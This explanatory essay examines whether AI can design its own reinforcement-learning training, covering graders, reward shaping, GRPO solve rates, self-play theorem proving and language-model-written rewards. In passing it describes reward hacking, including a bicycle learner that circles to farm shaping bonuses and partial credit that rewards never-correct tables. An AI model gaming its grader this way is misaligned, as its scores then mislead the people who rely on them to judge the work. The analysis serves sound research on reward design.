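# Can capable AI choose its own training tasks and narrow its own search in reinforcement learning?

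## What people decide before a reinforcement-learning run

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high scores more likely. For decades researchers used it mostly for games and robots. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also use it on models that have already learned to predict text. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They found growing demand for training on office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheet tables.

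People have usually prepared reinforcement-learning runs by hand. They choose the tasks, write the scoring rule, break up tasks that are too hard, and decide whether partly finished work earns any reward and what the model is allowed to do. Language models can already write code, invent exercises and mark answers, so they might be able to make these decisions too, and that might produce a model that is better at work people would pay for. Whether this works depends on what exactly the decisions are, and a single office task illustrates most of them.

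### One task, from workbook to update

Suppose a company wants a model that can turn a sheet of raw sales records into a table of revenue by region. The model in training is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The *environment* is the setting in which the policy acts, here a working spreadsheet program, with the available actions (read a range, write a formula, delete a row) and whatever each of them changes. A *task* consists of an instruction, a starting workbook and a *grader*, which in this case is a program that compares the finished workbook with a correct one. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. After a batch of rollouts comes the *update*, a small change to the policy's internal numbers that makes the actions in the better attempts more probable. Then the loop runs again, many times over. (Usage varies. Some people say "environment" for the setting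 and the task together.)

In reinforcement learning, the policy has to succeed on its own before there is anything to reinforce, because it isn't given chosen examples to imitate as in supervised fine-tuning. It can do so only because of its *pretrained prior*, the habits it has from earlier training. These habits make it more likely to start by summing a column than by deleting the sheet.

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The tasks came from ExcelForum, a public site where people post workbooks they are stuck on. A program collected posts with an attached workbook and replies. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, then worked out a solution with help from the replies, carried it out in Excel and saved the result as the reference workbook. During training, the policy read and edited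 a workbook over several turns until it finished or reached a step limit. The grader then recalculated the workbook and compared certain cells with the reference. Only a full match earned the reward, which makes this a *sparse reward*.

On SpreadsheetBench, a public test of 912 spreadsheet problems, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 23.4%, though training accounts for less than half of that rise. The AI decided how to solve each forum problem, and so determined the reference answer. People set the source of the tasks, the filters, the tools, the scoring rule and the step limit. The filters removed workbooks with Excel errors or values that no formula could compute. A wrong total that computed without an error would pass the filters, and training would then reward the policy for reproducing the mistake.

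### Five decisions

People first choose which work to train the model on. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories look for what is "valuable" and what is "quantifiable". Calculating revenue by region meets both criteria, but plenty of office work is valuable and hard to score, such as deciding which of six possible tables the sales director needs to see. Questions on an Excel forum are a reasonable proxy for valuable work, since somebody cared enough to ask them, but they over-represent problems on which people get stuck and under-represent routine work such as a firm's monthly report.

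Someone then has to decide how to grade the task, including which cells count, how much rounding to allow, and whether a typed number is acceptable where the user wanted a live formula. If the grader compares only values, a table with correct totals and an unreadable layout gets full marks. The people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked robustness against *reward hacking* (scoring well by exploiting the grader without doing what was intended) above every other quality of a task.

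The designers must also decide whether anything short of full success earns a reward. Adding such intermediate rewards is *reward shaping*, and theorists have worked out conditions under which it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *SheetAlign*, trained the same small model on forum tasks from Spreadsheet-RL, but with partial credit. They count the edits the task requires, the edits the program made and the edits it got right. Precision is the share of the edits made that are right, recall is the share of the required edits that are right, and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two. The progress reward is then

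$$R = 0.75\,F_1 + 0.25\,H,$$

where $H$ is 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise. Say the revenue table needs ten cells, and a program writes twelve, eight of them correctly. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80, $F_1$ is 0.73 and the reward is 0.55. Under the all-or-nothing rule the same workbook earns zero. The weight of 0.75 is a human judgement about how much an almost finished report is worth, and a different weight would train a somewhat different habit.

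People also decide whether to split up the work, which is called *decomposition*. Wang and colleagues had the model note where to edit, what to change and how to change it before writing any code. They also trained two policies, one to write the spreadsheet program and one to review it. People can instead leave each task whole and arrange the tasks from easy to hard.

People also decide which actions the policy may take. Limiting these actions is a form of *search restriction*, because the policy then explores fewer possibilities. Chi and colleagues supplied dedicated tools for finding headers, filling formulas and deleting rows, with Python code as a fallback. They allowed up to twenty simultaneous reads per turn but only one write at a time. Their reason was that a small model that deletes rows through its own code easily loses track of how the remaining rows shift. Taylor describes the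 trade-offs in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, a 2023 workshop paper. Too many actions slow learning, while too few can exclude the best solution. Very low-level actions force the policy to learn what people could have provided, and very high-level ones prevent fine adjustments.

In SheetAlign, the AI decided how to edit each workbook and whether to keep or revise a finished program. Tasks on which it had mixed results got priority in training the program-writing policy. People chose that priority rule, the partial-credit formula, the division into two policies and the pool of tasks.

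### Training scaffolding and harness

The chosen tasks, shaped rewards, subgoals and limits on the search together make up the *training scaffolding*. The *harness* is the software around a model when people use it, such as tools, memory and the handling of long inputs. The two are easy to confuse because the same spreadsheet tools, for example, can be part of both.

A reported improvement can come from the tools and interface people chose before the run as well as from training. Wang and colleagues report that in Spreadsheet-RL, a spreadsheet-specific harness raised accuracy from 12.0% to 15.6%, more tools raised it to 19.3%, and training then raised it to 23.4%. So 7.3 of the 11.4 points came before training. In their own system, the interface raised the untrained model's accuracy from 13.5% to 29.2%, and training added only 1.2 points. That small gain offers little support for partial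 credit, though the figure doesn't isolate its effect.

These calculations depend on the order of the steps, however. Chi and colleagues built their harness partly so that the untrained policy would succeed often enough to learn, so some of the later gains from training may be due to the harness.

### Why a task must sometimes fail and sometimes succeed

"Often enough" has a fairly exact meaning. Both spreadsheet projects used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same task and uses the group's average as the yardstick. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

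$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and the update makes rollouts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so. Take eight attempts at the revenue table, two of them correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, there is nothing to compare, and the policy does not change. The same happens if all eight succeed.

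In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that a group with $k$ successes in $G$ rollouts produces an update whose size is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This expression equals 0.50 for four successes in eight, 0.33 for one in eight, and zero for none or all. If the rollouts are independent and the *solve rate*, the share of rollouts that succeed, is $p$, the probability that a group contributes nothing is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

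At a solve rate of 2% an all-correct group practically never occurs, so the chance of a usable group is just the chance of at least one success, $1 - 0.98^G$:

| Rollouts on the task | Chance of at least one success at a 2% solve rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 15% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 128 | 92% |

This fits what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a minimum solve rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. The upper limit has a different rationale. At a 70% solve rate, a group of eight rollouts will all succeed or all fail only about 6% of the time, so the policy could still learn from the task, but it has less to gain than from a harder one.

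More rollouts give more chances of success without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. Raising the solve rate helps more. If a better choice of tools or a simpler version of the task raises it from 2% to 10%, the chance of a usable group of eight goes from 15% to 57%. Partial credit can also make a group usable, because eight failed workbooks can then receive different scores. These effects are the main practical case for training scaffolding, and they are why it matters who designs it.

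Bay and Yearick estimated how often a group of rollouts would contribute nothing, using Llama-3.1-8B's recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. The share was 44% with eight rollouts per problem and 17% with 64. They treat 11.2% of the problems as unable to contribute at any group size, because the model solved them either never or always in 64 recorded attempts. This slightly overstates how many hard problems are unusable, since a problem with a true solve rate of 2% has a 27% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. The proportions may also be quite different for office tasks such as spreadsheet work.

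A common remedy is to discard useless groups and sample others. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with 16 rollouts per problem. Adding the filter as the last of several changes raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The AI decided how to reword some questions so that their answers became whole numbers. People chose the collection of problems, the filter, the reward for correct answers and the penalty for overlong ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a drawback of the filter. When every problem has the same group size, very hard and very easy problems tend to drop out, and training drifts towards those of medium difficulty.

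*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum, because learning concentrates on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability. This is true, but GRPO only weights the tasks it receives. As the policy improves, more of them become too easy, so someone or something has to supply new ones.

### Two starting positions and three degrees

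Taylor holds that reinforcement learning is "fundamentally human in the loop". With current methods, people supply the reward function, decide to tackle a problem, choose how to formulate it and decide to put the trained system to work. He allows that agents may one day go out and learn tasks on their own, but in 2023 he thought they were unlikely to find, construct and deploy problems fully autonomously in the near future. A later survey, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, takes the same view even of systems that end up working alone.

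By contrast, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a simple reward in a rich environment. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go without a separate objective for any of them. They also imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and that might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion to collect more. If they are right, much of the structure that people build by hand is unnecessary in principle.

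*Reward is enough* makes a more modest claim than its title suggests. It offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs to learn from reward, accepts that the reward may come from people, and leaves open which environment to use. It even calls intermediate feedback essential when the stream of experience is very long. The rules of Go also define what counts as winning, but someone has to define what counts as success for a revenue report. Other researchers disputed the hypothesis itself in a published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*.

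The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Taylor's concern is where the reward comes from, and Silver and colleagues' is how much else a learner needs once it has one. A person could write a one-line reward and leave the rest to the machine, and both would have a point. Asking whether AI can "take over" training is therefore too coarse, and it helps to separate three degrees:

1. **AI drafts and people choose.** A model writes a hundred spreadsheet tasks with graders, and an employee decides which of them enter training.
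2. **AI chooses within limits set by people.** People specify Excel, financial reports and a permitted range of solve rates. Inside those limits the model invents, grades and selects tasks without anyone's approval.
3. **AI also sets the limits and the measure of usefulness.** The model decides that regional reports are worth learning and invoices are not, what a good report is, and when to change the standard.

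A rising score means less when the AI has chosen its own measure, since it could have picked one that is easy to satisfy. Evidence of economic usefulness then has to come from outside the training run, for instance from people who use the reports and would notice errors in them.

The degree can also differ from one decision to another within a single project. In Spreadsheet-RL, coding agents settled the reference answers under rules that people wrote, with no human expert checking each one, so AI was already choosing the answer key within limits. AI was not asked to draft the choice of work, the scoring rule or the permitted actions.

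## Theory: what shaping, subgoals and narrower search can supply

Theorists used grids, rooms and simulated bicycles to work out much of what training scaffolding can do, long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to office tasks. Their results bear on whether AI can design the scaffolding, because a good shaped reward or subgoal contains knowledge about the solution, which the designer, whether human or AI, has to get from somewhere.

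### Shaped rewards that leave the goal alone

If the designer in the revenue table example gives one point whenever the policy corrects a cell, the policy can collect unlimited points by repeatedly breaking a cell and correcting it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they chose the goal and the bonus and the learner decided how to ride. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

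Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the state before an action and $s'$ is the state after it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If the potential is the number of correct cells and $\gamma$ is 1, correcting a cell earns a point and making it wrong again loses that point.

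Over a whole path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the learner started. (In the spreadsheet example, the policy loses the points it gained when it submits the workbook.) All policies receive the same addition, so the best policy does not change.

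*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the result, gives a small example without discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back −1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent that repeats it enough times earns more than one that goes to the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back also loses 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

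Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other added reward may then make a worse policy score best. Such rewards aren't always harmful, but the designer has no general guarantee that they are harmless.

The cancellation matters for GRPO, which compares whole rollouts on the same task. If the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ in every rollout, they shift all eight scores equally, and subtracting the group average removes them. The policy still learns nothing from eight failures. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only a training method that credits each step separately.

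Partial credit for finished workbooks doesn't cancel, so it can provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, but for the same reason the guarantee doesn't cover it. Under the SheetAlign formula, a policy that always fills nine cells of a ten-cell table correctly and gets the tenth wrong scores 0.675. A policy that gets the whole table right 60% of the time and otherwise gets no cell right averages 0.60. Training on partial credit therefore favours the first policy, even though it never produces a correct table. The conflict disappears if some policy can get everything right, since that policy scores highest whether or not partial credit is given, but training scaffolding is mostly for tasks on which the policy is far from that.

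The most helpful potential is the optimal value function, $V^*(s)$, which is the expected reward from following the best policy from state $s$ onwards. Klassen points out that this would make learning easy. The best action in any state would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the learner would only need to consider the next step. But a designer who knows $V^*$ everywhere, and knows where each action leads, can already pick the best action and so has solved the task before training begins.

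Usable potentials are rough versions of this answer. In one experiment from the 1999 work, the learner had to pick up four flags on a grid in a fixed order and then reach a goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals already reached and $t$ an estimate of the steps the route takes. With two flags collected and $t = 40$, the potential is −20, a guess that half the route remains. The learner decided how to move. People set the order of the flags, which is most of the plan, and supplied the estimate of the distance.

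*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly how shaping supplies prior knowledge in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are higher by the potential $\Phi$. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how promising each state is. A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged, but if the estimates start too low, the learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal for the first time.

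### A million tries or 128

A toy problem illustrates how many tries a subgoal can save. The learner must make 20 choices correctly, each between two actions, and finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. If it guesses at random, it needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ tries on average.

Suppose there are checkpoints after the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth choices. At each one, the learner finds out that all its choices so far are right, and it can resume from there after a failure. A segment of five choices takes $2^5 = 32$ attempts on average, so all four take $4 \times 32 = 128$, and each attempt is shorter. Placement matters a good deal, since checkpoints after the second, fourth, sixth and twentieth choices would leave one segment of 14 and raise the expected total to 16,396.

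The saving depends on the checkpoints being correct. Suppose the second checkpoint accepts ten choices, one of them wrong. In the revenue task, this could be an instruction to delete all repeated rows first, even though some are real sales. A learner that can only move forward from a checkpoint will never finish. If it can go back, it can infer a problem after 150 failures in a row, which would have less than a 1% chance of happening if the checkpoint were correct. It then returns to the first checkpoint and searches the next ten choices together, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. The whole task takes about 1,270 attempts, ten times as many as with correct checkpoints but still far fewer than a million.

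An AI that proposes its own subgoals will sometimes propose false ones, so the training procedure's ability to discard those may matter as much as the subgoals' average quality.

### Options, and what happens when the other actions go

A designer can also give the learner actions that can last several steps. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls such an action an *option* and defines it by the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops when the door is open. Ordinary actions count as options that last one step.

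They tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. Eight ready-made options each led from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways. With a goal in a hallway, planning with these options gave every location an accurate value after two passes, while planning with single moves extended the accurate region by only one cell per pass.

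When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never completely solve the task, because those options ended at hallways. A learner restricted to them also did worse in the long run, reaching the goal only when a random slip took it there. Planning with both hallway options and single moves came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. In these experiments, the learner chose which option or move to take, while people drew the rooms, picked the hallways as subgoals, wrote each option's policy and set the goal.

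These results illustrate the trade-off that Taylor describes. Removing the single moves made the best policy unreachable, while adding options to them kept it reachable. However, Sutton and colleagues warn that using options indiscriminately can make a problem harder to compute. They also propose using a subgoal to improve an option's policy, which helps only if the subgoal is good.

### When the learner should want something else

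Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward. But a learner with limited time may never find that policy. In that case, training it on a reward that differs from the designer's goal can produce better results, as measured by that goal. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis call the search for such a reward the *optimal reward problem*.

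Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had set it out formally. A fitness function $\mathcal{F}$ scores everything that happens during the learner's life, and expresses what the designer wants. The optimal reward for a learner $A$ is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{F}(h)\big],$$

where $R_A$ is the set of rewards under consideration, $h$ is the history that results when $A$ learns from reward $r$ in some environment, and the average runs over the environments in which $A$ might find itself.

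In the main experiment, a learner lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. A program tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best of them penalised thirst. A hungry learner received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. The 0.04 difference was close to ideal, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the learner from eating often enough.

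Another experiment put food in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the learner's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded the learner for opening boxes from the start, so it could already open them when food appeared. In both experiments, an automated search chose the reward function and the learner chose its actions. People set the fitness function, the environments and the range of reward functions to try.

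Of all the classical results, this one comes closest to AI designing its own training. It also shows how much measurement that requires. Testing 3,240 rewards for just one life each takes 243 million steps and 3,240 fitness scores. A program can count meals almost instantly. But if fitness is whether a sales director makes better decisions with the revenue report, a single measurement may take months, so somebody has to choose a quicker substitute for the search to use.

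### Self-play on a map of theorems

In all these examples, the learner works on a task that somebody gave it. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study a system that also finds its own next tasks. The system does formal mathematics through *self-play*, which means that a model learns from problems that it or a partner model invents. A prover looks for proofs, a conjecturer invents theorems, and a checking program accepts a proof only if it is correct.

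They treat all theorems as points in a graph. Let $p$ be the success rate at which a prover counts as knowing a theorem. They connect theorems of similar difficulty, so that no prover's success rates on two neighbours differ by more than $p/2$. If $p$ is 0.5, a prover that succeeds half the time on one theorem succeeds at least a quarter of the time on each of that theorem's neighbours.

A round of training starts from theorems with known proofs. The prover trains on them until it has learned all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. The conjecturer moves from one of these theorems to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the system keeps the new theorem if the prover's success rate on it is at least $p/2$. The prover then attempts the new theorem until the checker accepts a proof, which is added to the training material for the next round.

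For rapid growth, the graph must be infinite and well connected, so that no finite group of theorems is nearly closed off from the rest. Chen and Li measure this with a constant $\kappa$. In the simplest version, at least a share $1/\kappa$ of the connections from any finite group must lead out of it. They prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the prover knows after $t$ rounds is then at least

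$$C\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t},$$

where $C$ depends on the starting material, the graph and $\varepsilon$. The bound grows exponentially when $\varepsilon < 1/(2\kappa^2)$. With $\kappa = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. With $\kappa = 10$ the prover may miss fewer than 0.5% of the theorems it trains on, or the guarantee of growth lapses.

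Much of this result follows directly from its assumptions, which are that the conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem and that every neighbour of a known theorem is within the prover's reach. The system therefore never faces problems on which its success rate is close to zero, and those are the problems training scaffolding is supposed to help with.

Chen and Li's own example, discrete logarithms, suggests that the connectivity condition is demanding too. The task is to find the exponent $z$ for which $g^z$ equals a given element of a finite group. Multiplying by $g$ turns one problem into the next, so neighbours are easy to generate and plausibly similar in difficulty. But the problems form a ring, and only two links lead out of any stretch of it, however long, so the theorem about exponential growth doesn't apply.

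Knowing many theorems is also a weak achievement if they are all variations on one idea, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li point to two earlier systems with this problem. STP needed hand-made filters to remove inelegant conjectures, and Minimo's conjecturer tended to produce longer statements instead of deeper ones. To address this, Chen and Li count the theorems within $\tau$ steps of something the prover knows. If one prover knows six theorems in a single cluster and another knows three in each of two clusters, many more theorems lie within $\tau$ steps of what the second knows.

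To steer the conjecturer, they measure the spread of its theorems $\mu$ by

$$\text{Div}_\tau(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2/\pi(x)}.$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that a random walk ends at theorem $x$ after starting from a theorem drawn from $\mu$ and taking $\tau$ steps, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of time that an endless random walk spends at $x$. If a graph has 1,000 theorems with equal $\pi$, and the walk always ends at one of 100 of them with equal probability, the measure is 0.1. It reaches its maximum of 1 when $q(x) = \pi(x)$ for every theorem.

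Their improved conjecturer picks neighbours that increase this number, so it leaves a dense cluster sooner. For one special family of graphs, with clusters of $M$ theorems that each connect to $r$ others, they prove an upper limit on the number of steps needed for a good spread. This limit is smaller than the one for random steps by a factor of order $M/r^2$. They believe both limits are tight in the worst case but have not proved it. The measure rewards variety, which is not the same as importance, and unlike some other proposers, this conjecturer does not aim at particular unsolved problems.

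### Whether scaffolding can come from nothing

There is a general argument that a model cannot design useful training for itself. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. Let $X$ be what the model should learn and $Z_t$ the model after round $t$. If the model writes its own training data and nothing from outside enters the loop, then

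$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to loops that have no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed grader independent of the model. Such a loop cannot systematically learn more about $X$, and in practice small errors will usually make it lose some of what it had.

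The evidence from training runs is consistent with this theory but doesn't settle the matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero, a method in which a model poses mathematics questions and takes its own most frequent answer as the correct one. People set the reward formulas, the difficulty filter and the test. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round 4 of 15 and later declined. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, conclude from a coding task that self-play keeps working only if each round offers more to learn than the one before. They suggest bringing in outside context and new sources of tasks.

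A rise before the decline is compatible with the inequality, which limits what a model contains but does little to limit how well the model uses it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate this with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of the game and its own matches. Classical information theory appears to imply that it learned almost nothing, since anyone with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules. Real learners have limited computing power, so computation can turn what the rules only imply into something they can use. Finzi and colleagues call the structure that a limited learner can extract from data *epiplexity*, and they add that more of it does not guarantee relevance to any particular task.

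So the argument has to distinguish between facts that follow from what the model already has and facts that don't. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes much the same distinction. More computation can give better access to what fixed data imply, while new facts about the outside world need observation, intervention or independent checking. For example, a model can work out the total for the northern region from the sales records, but it can't work out from them whether the sales director counts online orders by warehouse or by customer address.

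A capable model also starts with its pretrained prior, which comes mostly from text that people wrote. In the 20-choice problem, suppose the prior makes each choice right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 20 right is then $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so the learner needs about 87 tries on average without checkpoints, compared with about 12 segment attempts with the four checkpoints. Experiments are needed to measure how far pretraining narrows the search on actual tasks, but this example shows why a strong model may need less scaffolding than one without pretraining, and why it may be able to propose some itself.

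The model can also run programs. When a spreadsheet program recalculates a workbook, the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so the loop is no longer closed. Scaffolding changes how much the model learns from each attempt. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A blind first try at all 20 choices yields about 0.00002 bits on average, while a try at a five-choice segment yields about 0.2. A model that finds a sound intermediate test, such as whether the regional totals add up to the grand total, learns far more from the same computer time. I think this is a good answer to the claim that self-made scaffolding is impossible, but a weak answer to the worry that a model may train towards the wrong thing.

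### What office work leaves undefined

All these results take the final measure of success as given. Ng and colleagues start from a reward, Sutton and colleagues from a goal on the grid, Singh and colleagues from a fitness function, and Chen and Li from a checker that never errs. Once that measure is fixed, the theory leaves AI plenty of room to choose rewards, subgoals and tasks. It offers no method for deciding whether regional reports are worth learning to produce, or what makes one good.

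Chen and Li's condition on neighbouring tasks is also less plausible for spreadsheets. Two workbooks can look almost the same but differ sharply in difficulty because one stores its dates as text. So when a model creates the next task by making a small change to the last one, its solve rate may change a lot.

Of the assumptions, losing the perfect checker may do the most harm. Suppose a grader accepts every correct workbook and also 5% of the wrong ones. If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, about 31% of the accepted workbooks are wrong. At a solve rate of 2%, near the minimum that practitioners gave Barber and Denain, 71% are wrong, so the policy learns to repeat mostly mistakes on that task.

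## Experiments in which a language model writes the reward

Much of the evidence on AI-written rewards comes from simulated robots, and some comes from a racing game. Simulated robots are common in this research because a program can measure their success almost perfectly and with almost no effort, which isn't possible for office work. For example, it can read from the simulator how far a robot walked or whether a cup is the right way up.

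### The standard loop and Eureka

These experiments all follow roughly the same loop. A language model gets a goal in words, along with the environment's code or a list of its variables, and writes one or more reward programs. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on each program. The policies are ranked by some measure of success, and the language model receives the best program and a record of how training went, then writes new programs. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, except that they searched a fixed range of rewards, while a language model can write any reward that can be expressed in code and starts with some idea of what might work.

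*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) established the method with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks, from walking robots to pairs of robot hands that throw objects or turn a cup. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs in each round. Each task had five searches of five rounds, or 400 training runs in total. This was practical because the simulator sped up training by a factor of up to a thousand.

Each reward program was a sum of named parts, and the feedback showed GPT-4 how the value of each part changed during training, along with the final score. If a part's value stayed flat, the policy wasn't responding to it. In a task where a hand turns an object, GPT-4 changed a constant in the orientation term, put a limit on the term for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for the object's spin. When the feedback contained only the final score, average performance on one group of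 tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of 29 tasks: all nine in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. The training settings favoured the experts, since people had tuned those settings to suit the expert rewards.

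Each task came with a score that defined success, however, and Eureka's search used that score to pick the best rewards. The comparison with the experts used the same score, though the experts may have cared about other things too. Another test suggests that such a score can miss things people care about. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one with the best score.

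Eureka's best-known result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, also depended on people splitting the task into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A hand that trained on spinning from the start never completed a turn. In these experiments the AI wrote and revised the reward programs, while people fixed the tasks, the scores, the simulator, the observations and actions, and the training settings.

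### Gran Turismo: a goal without a score

Many goals don't come with a score. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025; not the Ma cited earlier) tried to design a reward without one for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The goal was one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared their results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined its reward over time.

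Each search had four rounds. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs from the goal and a commented list of variables, without seeing the game's physics. A separate program ran each reward program on random inputs and returned any errors to GPT-4o to fix.

A filter then reduced the ten rewards to five before any training. It used pairs of driving segments from earlier rounds for which the system already had a preference, and checked whether the new reward preferred the same segment. If it agreed on $P$ of $n$ pairs, its alignment was

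$$\sigma = \frac{2P-n}{n},$$

which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for a coin toss. The filter probably contributed little. By Ma and colleagues' own analysis it needs about 100 comparisons before it is comfortably better than chance, and each round supplied only ten.

After training five policies, the system used GPT-4.1 to compare them in pairs from video and driving data, and a statistical model ranked them from the ten comparisons. GPT-4.1's judgments matched those of people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, GPT-4.1's judgments matched theirs 63% of the time. One of the authors then watched the top-ranked policy and wrote a comment, which went into the next prompt.

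Ma and colleagues tested each final policy in a four-lap race, starting it in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. A policy was counted as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten searches produced a policy within these limits, and three of those policies finished higher on average than GT Sophy. The best one averaged 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert.

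In one simpler version of the system, a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, and only three of ten searches ended with a policy inside the limits. In another, a person commented but the system wrote one reward per round instead of five, and eight of ten searches succeeded by the same measure. So a person's short comments did more for fair driving than the four extra candidates per round. Commenting also took little effort, since at most three comments per search could influence a later reward.

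The AI-written rewards were less varied than one would expect from their number. After Ma and colleagues retuned the weights of the rewards' components, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with one of the best of them. The language model mostly picked the right things to reward, and the difficulty was in deciding how much weight to give each, as with the choice of 0.75 for partial credit in SheetAlign.

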